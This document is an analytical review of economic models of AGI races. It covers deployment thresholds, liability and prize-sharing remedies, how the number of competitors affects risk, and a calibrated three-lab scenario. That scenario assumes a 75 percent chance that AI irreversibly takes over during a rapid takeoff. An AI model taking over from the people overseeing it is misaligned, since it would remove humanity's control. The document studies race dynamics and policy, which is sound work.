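The preemption threshold is the value of AGI above which deploying first beats letting a rival deploy first. To find it, set the two payoffs equal. The term (1 − q)D is on both sides and cancels, which leaves (1 − 2S)qV = I, or

V = I/((1 − 2S)q)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The shared loss dropped out of the two-firm example in the same way.

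The survival threshold is the value above which deploying has positive expected value, catastrophe included. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives

V = (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q)

The loss stays in this formula because the comparison is with the no-AGI baseline.

Suppose that the investment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. The preemption threshold is 1/0.5, or 2, and the survival threshold is 6/0.5, or 12. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse. If the shared loss doubles to 20, the region runs from 2 to 22.

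| Value of AGI | Leader expects | Follower expects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5 | −5 | −5.25 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 8 | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| 12 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 16 | +2 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 22 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Two of Tan's printed formulas need correcting. Tan's condition for the region to exist contains V, which cannot be right, because whether one threshold lies below the other does not depend on what AGI happens to be worth. When the follower gets nothing, the printed condition says only that the current value is below the survival threshold. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the correct condition from the same thresholds:

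D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

If S is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the region exists whenever there is any loss and any chance of suffering it. Tan also writes the width of the region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative. If the subtraction is reversed, Tan's conclusion holds, and a larger loss widens the region. In the example, each extra unit of loss adds one unit of width.

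### Where a firm that might lose breaks even

The survival threshold applies to a player that is certain to come first. A firm with an even chance of leading or following expects the average in the last column, which stays negative until the value of AGI reaches 22. At a value of 16, the leader gains 2, but a firm that doesn't know whether it will lead expects to lose 1.5. So Tan's region leaves out some races that have negative expected value for both firms before they know who will win.

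In the two-firm example with a prize of 100 and a loss of 300, research costs nothing and AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, so Tan's formulas give a preemption threshold of 0 and a survival threshold of 75. The prize is above both, but firms with an even chance of winning would need a prize of 150 to break even.

22 is also what Tan calls the social planner's threshold, the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two players together. It equals (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q, which counts the loss twice because both players suffer it. Tan notes that the loss still cancels with more players. In the winner-takes-all case with five players, the preemption threshold would stay at 2, while a planner who counted all five losses would wait until the value reached 52.

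Even Tan's planner ignores harms and benefits to people outside the race. If a catastrophe also did 100 units of harm to the public, the threshold for two players would be 122. Counting benefits to the public would lower that threshold.

### What if the rival would wait?

The loss cancels because Tan assumes that the follower suffers the catastrophe with probability 1 − q, the same as the leader. This is correct if the rival deploys at the same moment with equally risky AGI. In that case, holding back changes who wins but not how dangerous AGI is.

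Suppose instead that the rival would wait until its AGI was safer. A player that held back would then face a smaller risk, so the two loss terms would no longer match. If q′ is the chance that the rival's later AGI is safe, and a player that holds back gets none of its value, deploying first is better only when

V > (I + (q′ − q)D)/q

This ignores any discount for time. The table gives the threshold for the earlier example.

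| Chance that the rival's later AGI is safe | Threshold if D is 10 | Threshold if D is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (rival deploys now) | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 |
| 100%, or rival never deploys | 12 | 22 |

The size of the loss makes no difference only in the first row. If the rival would wait long enough to reach 90 percent, doubling the loss raises the threshold from 10 to 18, so a worse catastrophe deters deployment. The last row is the survival threshold.

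Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back survives as long as its enemy is also deterred, so Tan sets the payoff from waiting at about zero. The threshold for striking first is then (I + (1 − q)D)/q, which rises with the loss and equals the survival threshold when the follower gets nothing. Tan argues that AGI is different because nobody could retaliate against a country that had it. Even without the threat of retaliation, though, a rival still has a reason to hold back if it would itself lose by deploying.

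A value of 8 is well inside the region. A player that deploys alone expects −2, and both players get 0 if neither ever deploys. A player therefore does better to hold back if it is confident its rival will. If it expects the rival to deploy, it should try to go first, since an even chance of leading is worth −3.5 and following is worth −5. So when each player makes a single choice, both deploying and both holding back are equilibria throughout the region. In the two-firm example with a prize of 100, mutual restraint was not an equilibrium, because a lone racer gained. The technology in Tan's region is more dangerous, and restraint is easier to sustain there.

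Tan accepts part of this when discussing verification. If monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold. Tan also warns that monitoring can backfire near the end of the race, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy its own unsafe system.

In several other models, the rival may hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. It finds that if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard often does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm can pause on its own and benefit from its rival's interest in avoiding disaster, which sets a minimum on the value of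 pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a pause removes the risk, a race that both sides feel forced to join is one of four possible outcomes, and is most likely when the two are evenly matched. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that a large enough loss can support restraint.

Tan's *Nuclear fallacy*, written for general readers and published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states race because they see defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formulas leave out the harm of defeat, since they assume that a follower loses nothing if its rival builds safe AGI. Suppose the follower instead loses K. Following becomes worse by qK, which lowers the preemption threshold by K. In the example, a loss of 1 would halve that threshold, from 2 to 1, and leave the survival threshold at 12. Fear of defeat can therefore start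 a race at a much lower value of AGI than the prize alone would.

Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race, because it would raise estimates of D, which does not affect the preemption threshold. But people would probably also revise q, on which the threshold depends. If the disaster lowered their estimate of the chance that AGI is safe from 50 to 25 percent, the preemption threshold would double to 4 and the survival threshold would rise from 12 to 34. Players would wait for a more valuable AGI before deploying, but they would deploy at a loss over a much wider range of AGI values.

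### A player that thinks itself safer

Tan next supposes that a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Going first then has a second benefit, since it replaces the rival's riskier AGI with the player's own. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. When the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

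V = (I − D(q_self − q_rival))/q_self

If a player thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival has a 45 percent chance, a loss of 10 lowers the threshold from 2 to 1. With a loss of 20, the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy an AGI worth nothing to it to keep the rival from going first. Being more worried about a catastrophe therefore gives a player more reason to hurry. Tan cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among the AI leaders who justify racing this way.

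The formula is the same as the one from the table for a rival that waits, but with the difference in safety reversed. Again, the size of the loss drops out of the formula only when both players' AGI is equally risky.

A player that is right about its rival reduces the danger by deploying first. In the example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 55 to 50 percent, provided the rival was about to deploy. But both players can believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong.

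Hurrying can also erase a player's safety advantage over the rival it is trying to beat. In Tan's formula for safety, a player whose AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe would lower that chance to about 44.5 percent, slightly below its rival's, by cutting its research time by 15 percent.

### Charging the leader for unsafe AGI

Tan's first remedy is a financial charge on only the player that deploys unsafe AGI. The follower doesn't pay it, so the charge doesn't cancel out when a player compares deploying first with coming second. If the charge is C and the follower gets no share, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − q)C)/q.

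| Charge if AGI is unsafe | Preemption threshold | Value at which the leader breaks even after the expected charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 10, equal to D | 12 | 22 |
| 20, equal to 2D | 22 | 32 |

A charge of D moves the leader's deployment threshold to where the region used to end, and a charge of 2D moves it to the planner's threshold. Tan calls the second result the double liability rule. The charge has to cover both firms' losses because neither loss otherwise affects the leader's choice. Economists would normally expect a charge of D, the harm to the rival, to be enough. It would be enough if the rival would never deploy, because the leader would then already take its own loss into account, and a charge of D would move its threshold to 22.

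Tan says that a charge of 2D eliminates the region, but that is true only if the charge does not count as a loss to the leader. After paying it, the leader breaks even at a value of 32, as the last column shows. At a value of 26, the leader expects −3 from deploying and −5 from following, so it still deploys at an expected loss. The charge makes deployment worthwhile for the two players and whoever receives the money, taken together, even when the leader expects to lose.

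No court could collect after a global catastrophe, so Tan wants the leader to hand over the money before deploying, through a bond or an account that an independent custodian controls. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, even if nothing went wrong, whereas it pays the charge in the formula only if its AGI is unsafe. Because the forfeit would be certain, it could be smaller. In the example, a forfeit of 10 would have the same effect as a charge of 20 that the leader pays half the time.

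Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more practical for disasters that people would survive, such as a power grid failure. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

When certification decides who forfeits the deposit, the certifier's strictness may matter more than the deposit's size, because a leader with a certificate pays nothing. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which two firms choose when to release AI and the first gets more of the market. A tax equal to the public harm from an early release helps, but firms still release too early because they gain by being first. A minimum quality standard can solve the problem, since a firm cannot get ahead of its rival by releasing a system that fails it.

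In Qi's model, a compulsory waiting period is worse than no rule. Suppose firms would have released after 12 months of work, and a regulator makes them announce a finished system three months before release. To keep their place in the queue, they announce after nine months. The release date stays the same, but the system gets three months less work. This result assumes that firms stop improving a system once they announce it, and it would weaken if regulators allowed safety fixes during the wait.

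### Giving the follower a share

Tan's second remedy is to give the follower a larger share of AGI's value. This raises the preemption threshold, because a firm gains less by going first, and the survival threshold, because the leader keeps less of the value.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
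| 20% | 3.3 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 5 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 |

Small shares widen the region. It is widest at a share of about 30 percent, returns to its original width at 40 percent, and closes only at 5/11, or about 45.5 percent. Tan's condition for reaching the planner's threshold, S = (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D), gives the same 5/11. The two conditions always agree because the leader and the follower each expect a payoff of zero where the region closes, so their payoffs add up to zero, which is how Tan defines the planner's threshold.

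The width of the region is a poor guide to whether a small share helps. A player's choice depends on the preemption threshold, which rises with the share. A 20 percent share prevents deployment at values between 2 and 3.3, where it would have harmed the two players together. The region widens at the top only because the leader now gives part of its gain to the follower at values from 12 to 15, which leaves the two together no worse off.

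The follower's share needed to close the region depends on the investment cost. If that cost rose from 1 to 5, a third would be enough, because the follower would get its share without paying for the research. A larger catastrophe raises the required share toward one half, but never above it. At exactly one half, going first is never the better choice, however valuable and safe AGI becomes, because the follower gets as much as the leader and avoids the investment cost. Tan regards some overshooting as a useful safety margin because a delay does less harm than a catastrophe.

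Tan recommends combining the two remedies, which allows a smaller charge. If the follower gets a 20 percent share, a charge of 11.2 is enough to reach the planner's threshold of 22. Without the share, the charge would have to be 20.

### Donating the prize

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause. But in the original proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the donations are meant to benefit humanity broadly, and a rival that comes second has no special claim on them.

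In Tan's model, it makes a large difference whether the leader donates a share of the prize or pays it to the rival. Both lower the reward for leading, but paying the rival also raises the reward for following. If the leader donates 45 percent of the prize, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to about 3.6, whereas paying the same amount to the rival would raise it to 20. The leader would have to donate about 91 percent to raise the threshold to 22.

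Having both players care about the good causes doesn't help, because they would then benefit from the donation whoever made it, so its value cancels just as the shared loss does. But caring does keep the survival threshold down. If both players valued donated money as much as their own, that threshold would stay at 12, and the region would close when the leader donated five sixths of the prize.

Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to abandon a clause after learning one another's capabilities, and that a leader can gain by signing one even when it knows that it is ahead.

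Suppose the leader is 60 percent certain to avoid a disaster and values a donated prize half as much as one it keeps. By their formulas, a clause that donates 57 percent of the prize makes the race completely safe and raises the leader's expected value from 0.60 to about 0.71 of the prize. The leader can therefore gain more from a clause than it gives up when the clause leads firms to develop more carefully. Tan's thresholds omit this gain because they hold the chance of safety fixed.

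### Paying for safety research through a matchmaker

Liability and prize-sharing both need someone with the power to enforce them. Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative, an independent matchmaker that helps labs share computing power, data and design discoveries, and charges a fee for each deal to fund AI safety research. Liability and prize-sharing raise the preemption threshold, while this scheme lowers the survival threshold to meet it.

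Kapelko thinks labs would pay the matchmaker because negotiating such deals directly is expensive. They have to find out what each can offer without giving away secrets, settle who owns the results and check that the other side complies. A lab that used the matchmaker once and then dealt with its partner directly would lose access to later deals.

The cooperation makes the race more dangerous, because labs that pool their resources reach AGI sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage from each deal. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

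Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time if the deals keep coming, the research doesn't speed up AI progress too much, and the follower gets some share of the prize. With no share, the region exists whenever AGI has less than a 100 percent chance of being safe. Even with the 10 percent share in the example, the region closes only when that chance reaches 98.75 percent. By Tan's formula for safety, this takes about six times as much accumulated progress as reaching 50 percent.

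When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the flow of deals shortens the wait by only about 30 percent. The value of AGI may reach the preemption threshold before the wait is over, so Kapelko wants the scheme to start well before AGI is close.

The greatest danger is that safety research also makes AI more capable. Work on how AI systems function internally, for example, can help people improve them as well as control them. Kapelko shows that if this spillover exceeds a certain level, the fund cannot win its race against AI progress, no matter how many deals the matchmaker arranges. In a stricter version of the calculation, any spillover at all means that too many deals do more harm than good. Kapelko would have the fund pay only for projects whose results have little correlation with general AI capability, but notes that no available method can eliminate the spillover from some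 safety research.

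## Whether more competitors always make the race worse

An extra firm takes a share of the prize and may also make a catastrophe more likely. Either effect can push a race past the critical market size. Whether the danger rises depends on how one firm's recklessness affects everyone's risk, and in some models extra firms make the race safer.

### Teams that give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that several later ones extend, including the windfall model by Bova and colleagues. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

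Each team values building safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus the enmity, which measures how much teams mind a rival's win. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that does not depend on the number of rivals. But the cut can hurt the team only if it wins, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm from the cut without reducing the gain. In equilibrium, safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and n, capped at 1.

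The table gives the probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5. When the maximum capability is 1, talent and luck can add as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution, and at 4 they can add four times as much.

| Maximum capability | Teams know the capability of | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | themselves only | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | every team | 42% | 67% |
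| 4 | nobody | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | themselves only | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | every team | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the fifth row, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the maximum capability is above about 3.8, where the probability of disaster is already about 5 percent or less.

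What teams know about capabilities affects safety more than that exception does. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. If they know every team's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams.

The table shows that knowing everyone's capability can be better or worse than knowing only one's own, depending on the other numbers. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds public information less risky than private information, except where small leads are highly decisive. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, describes two opposing effects of learning about rivals. Teams that find they are close may cut back on safety, while a team that finds it is far behind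 may give up.

### From one competitor to two

A year before co-writing the 2026 paper on the critical market size, Polborn reached nearly the opposite result. Polborn's opening example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody could be certain beforehand whether a bomb would cross the threshold for one.

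In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, such as limits on how much an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but if any player loosens them beyond an unknown level, the technology destroys everyone. The probability of this depends only on the most reckless player's choice.

A player more cautious than its most reckless rival gains nothing from its caution, because it could loosen its restrictions to the rival's level and become stronger without adding any danger. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction. Loosening restrictions further does add danger, and the player that values the prize most is the most tempted to do it. A shared level is an equilibrium only if it is already risky enough to deter that player from loosening further, whatever the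 others prefer.

To see how the number of players matters, suppose that the catastrophe probability p is proportional to the loosest level. Suppose also that doubling its level multiplies a player's odds against any given rival by four. There are n players, with a prize V and a shared loss D. If all are at the same level and one goes 1 percent further, then, leaving out the common factor of 1 percent:

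- it wins more often, which is worth 2(1 − p)V(n − 1)/n²
- a catastrophe is more likely, which costs p(D + V/n), the shared loss plus the player's expected prize

Setting these equal gives the safest equilibrium:

p/(1 − p) = 2V(n − 1)/(n(nD + V))

The table uses a prize of 50 and a loss of 100.

| Players | Catastrophe probability | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about +50 |
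| 2 | 16.7% | +4.2 |
| 3 | 16.0% | −2.0 |
| 4 | 14.3% | −3.6 |
| 5 | 12.7% | −4.0 |
| 10 | 8.4% | −3.8 |

(The formula rules out only small steps. With ten players it gives 7.9 percent, but at that level a player would gain by going much further than the rest, so the last row uses the lowest probability at which nobody would.)

A lone developer always wins, so it has no reason to take risks until a second player enters. After that, each new player makes it less likely that a little extra strength will decide who wins, so the gain from recklessness falls. The downside hardly changes because, as Polborn notes, a player loses 100 in a catastrophe no matter how many others do.

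In the small model derived earlier, extra speed was dangerous to a firm only when it won, so the expected harm from recklessness was also divided by n, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player that goes too far destroys itself even if it would have lost the contest.

The table still shows a critical number of players, with expected payoffs turning negative between two and three. The third player makes the race slightly safer, but payoffs fall because the prize is divided further. With these assumptions the cutoff is 2 + V/D, or 2.5, which happens to be the same formula as in the small model. If doubling a player's level only doubled its odds, the players would take less risk and their expected payoff would stay positive however many there were, so a race can also become safer without ever being a losing one.

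### How far Polborn's result reaches

The result holds when the prize is worth no more than the loss. Polborn considers this condition mild, since almost anyone would refuse a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. It also covers most races in which firms could expect to lose, because a small shared loss seldom outweighs a large prize. If the prize is worth between one and five times the loss, the race is most dangerous with three players.

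It also describes only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by every player is always an equilibrium too, because a player that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn follows an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. That seems more plausible for two firms than for ten, since if one firm abandons restraint, the others no longer have a reason for it. If the contest is decisive enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize.

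Polborn's comparison keeps the most reckless player's preferences the same as others join, but real entrants may be more reckless than the firms already racing. Suppose two firms each value the prize at 20, which gives a catastrophe probability of 8.3 percent. If a third firm that values it at 50 joins, the probability rises to 16 percent. The two cautious firms match the newcomer's level, although each now expects to lose about 10.

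Other work supports the claim that adding a second competitor makes the race worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where risk also depends only on the most advanced technology, two rivals always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

But a second firm can also make the first more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose AI systems may share the same flaws. Releasing one system reveals whether it is safe, so each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. The firms can release earlier or later than would maximise their joint profit. Waiting makes sense in this model because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, but withdrawal would not help after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

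### When firms can lose only the prize

Polborn's result also depends on a loss that stays the same size as more players join. If D is zero in the formula above, each player loses only its expected prize in a catastrophe, and that prize shrinks with every new rival. The right-hand side becomes 2(n − 1)/n, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 50 percent with two players to 57 percent with three and 60 percent with four.

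The same thing happens in *Racing to Ruin*, where a disaster costs firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, but their example of a contest for market share extends easily to n equal firms. In that extension, the hazard at which a firm would stop if its rivals stood still rises with (n − 1)/n, so more firms raise the upper limit on how far the race can go. The view that extra competitors are harmless or even helpful therefore applies better when a firm's owners fear for their lives than when they fear only for their investment.

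*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played companies choosing between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The companies did not share the cost of a catastrophe, since a setback could wipe out only the winner's earnings. As the number of players increased from three to five, unsafe choices neither rose nor fell steadily, and the pattern differed between language models. Some models could recall the rules but could not work out their expected payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about how firms would behave.

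### The cost of taking part

All these models take the number of competitors as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) ask which teams would enter if research is expensive and losers don't get their money back. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

For example, suppose the prize is 100 and no team can have more than a 50 percent chance of building AGI, however much it spends. One unit of research costs the better team 10 and its rival 12.5. To find a team's chance of winning, divide its research by one plus the total research of both teams, then halve the result. The one represents the difficulty of the problem. The better team buys 4 units for 40, which gives it a 40 percent chance of winning 100, worth 40, so it just breaks even. Any research by the rival would then return less than 10 per unit,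 which is below its cost of 12.5, so the rival stays out.

In general, only the team with the best combination of technology and cost enters the race, unless others match it exactly. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an AGI race will never have many competitors, and in 2018 they estimated that there were no more than "half a dozen or so" serious contenders.

If the better team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it spends less, which lets its rival compete. In the example, the better team buys 0.8 units of research and the rival buys 2.2. The race now has two teams instead of one, but total research falls from 4 units to 3. The number of competitors is therefore a poor measure of how hard they are racing.

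Naudé and Dimitri worry that a race could produce an unsafe AGI, but their model doesn't include a catastrophe. Adding a shared loss would not make entry more attractive, because the loss would cancel out here too. High costs can therefore keep weaker firms out of a dangerous race, as the entry cost did in the small model. Under Polborn's assumptions, though, keeping them out makes the race much safer only if a single competitor remains.

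### What a new firm brings with it

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms share a fixed pool of resources, however many firms there are, whereas Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power. Gan works out the effect of adding labs under two assumptions about risk.

In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same however many labs there are. As more labs join, each is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from, so it races harder. In the alternative version, each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. If the prize is three times the value of a lab's existing business, the pressure to race is greatest with three labs, and with more than three, each lab can become more careful. In Gan's calibrated cases, which run from one to five labs, total risk still rises with each added lab.

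Adding labs can increase the total risk of catastrophe even if each lab becomes more careful. Five labs, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, create a total risk of about 23 percent. Ten labs at 3 percent each create about 26 percent. This does not happen in Polborn's model because all players face the same unknown threshold, so ten players at a given level are no more dangerous than one.

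| Model | Whose choices set the danger | What a catastrophe costs a firm | What a new firm brings | Danger as firms are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Its stake in a safe AI | Its own capability | Usually rises |
| Small model | The winner's | The prize and a fixed loss | No resources | Rises |
| Polborn | The most reckless player's | The prize and a fixed loss | No resources | Peaks at two if the loss is at least as large as the prize |
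| Gan | Every lab's | The prize and its business | Its own computing power | Rises in the calibrated cases |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms' division of resources between speed and safety | A shared loss | A share of a fixed pool | Rises |

Extra firms are dangerous in the small model even though it has no resources to divide. It differs from Polborn's model mainly in making the winner the only source of danger, and that is enough to reverse the result. For AGI, which model fits better depends on whether a lab could cause a catastrophe with a system that would have lost the race. If it could, and if labs' systems are likely to fail at about the same level of capability, Polborn's assumption is better. If their systems can fail for unrelated reasons, each extra lab adds another chance of disaster.

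The answer matters for mergers. They make AGI safer in the 2026 model, but in the example from Polborn's model, a merger that reduces three firms to two raises the probability of catastrophe from 16 to 16.7 percent. Each remaining firm goes from an expected loss to an expected gain, so both might welcome the merger even though the public would be slightly less safe unless the two firms then merged into one.

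## Which parameters matter most in a calibrated race

A race can change when a competitor joins, the prize grows, a head start counts for more, or safety research becomes more productive. To compare such changes, Gan assigns values to the parameters of a race among three labs, then varies them one at a time.

Gan's model has no cutoff beyond which racing has negative expected value, because its payoffs can't fall below zero. The model instead measures how much faster labs go when they race than under the common rule that is best for them jointly.

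The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates from data. The most important ones come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The example has three companies, 18 months of very rapid progress at full speed, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The forecasters offer these figures "for the sake of example" and call themselves "highly uncertain" about the speed and about how hard it is to make AI safe. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan adds that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

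### From automated coding to AGI

Gan's race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between them the takeoff period. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. A lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

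Progress accelerates because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. A lab that puts half its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months, but it spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the capability scale. The second half takes only about 3 months and carries three quarters of the danger.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from having a capable model in use and builds up with time, while the rest comes from training stronger models and builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge lowers both parts. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any later level of capability by about 64 percent.

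A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With the scenario's numbers, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the drawback of the extra time.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

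### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Suppose n identical labs are going at the same speed, and one of them considers finishing a month later. Let h be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took the extra month. For the lab that slows down alone, the month has three effects, each measured as a fraction of its expected payoff:

- The danger falls by only h/n, because each lab creates 1/n of the hazard.
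- The payoff comes a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.
- The lab is less likely to win the prize, which costs k(n − 1)s/n.

The parameter k measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by e^k. The parameter s is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and the labs' own businesses make up the rest.

The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying through by n gives

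h ≥ nr + k(n − 1)s

Under a common rule, every lab takes the extra month together. The labs jointly count the whole reduction in hazard, and none of them loses ground, so the condition is only

h ≥ r

In the main scenario there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month, k is 7.5 percent, and the prize is half of the industry's value. A head start of a year then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If its two rivals are level with each other, a lab that is a year ahead wins 55 percent of the time. The hazard saved must reach

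0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = about 8.3 percent a month

The first number reflects discounting. The second arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the third reflects what a lab loses by falling behind in the race. Under a common rule the requirement is 0.25 percent, so racing labs demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

The three racing labs settle at a speed where the probability of catastrophe would still fall by about 2 percentage points if they all took one more month.

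The scenario assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. At that speed, a month of delay saves 8.3 percent, but discounting and the uncounted hazard explain only 0.75 percent. Gan set k high enough to make up the difference rather than measuring it, which is partly why the contest looks so important.

### Racing and the common rule

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
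|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row contains Gan's starting assumptions, so the 75 percent is not a finding. The model's results are in the other rows.

A research share of 0.06 percent can still be a lot of computing power, because the total keeps doubling. After 69 months a lab has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, so 0.06 percent of that is more than its entire original stock. Real computing power might not keep growing at that rate for almost six years, especially if labs had little research to use it for.

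The labs themselves would gain from the common rule. By Gan's payoff formula, a racing lab expects about 24 percent of what it would get if AGI arrived immediately and safely, compared with about 79 percent under the rule.

The last row may be the most relevant to policy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. If a common rule can delay AGI by no more than a year, it removes 28 points of risk instead of 69.

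### How much of the danger the contest explains

Racing labs go faster than the common rule calls for because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The table shows how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard for labs to accept it, followed by the catastrophe probability, when Gan removes one or both of these reasons.

| | Speed helps a lab win | Speed does not help |
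|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the hazard it creates | 8.3%; 75% | 0.75%; 12% |
| Each lab counts all of it | 2.75%; 33% | 0.25%; 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes labs count all of their hazard, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share of the gap averages 65 percent across the two orders.

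The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to justify any private sacrifice, and losing ground to rivals is by far the largest sacrifice. A policy that reduced either force would therefore also weaken the other. Making labs liable for all of their hazard would remove 42 points of risk even if they competed for the prize as hard as before.

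### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes one feature of the main scenario. In the rows that change the takeoff length, Gan also adjusts the hazard so that labs using 50 percent of their computing power for capability research would still face a 75 percent risk.

| Change | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 6% |
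| Two labs | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| k halved | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| k doubled | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Prize worth one lab's business, not three | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| Prize worth nine labs' businesses | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% | 5% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |
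| 10% of computing power for safety | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | 54% | 4% |
| 12-month takeoff | 95% | 79% | 8% |
| 36-month takeoff | 33% | 66% | 4% |

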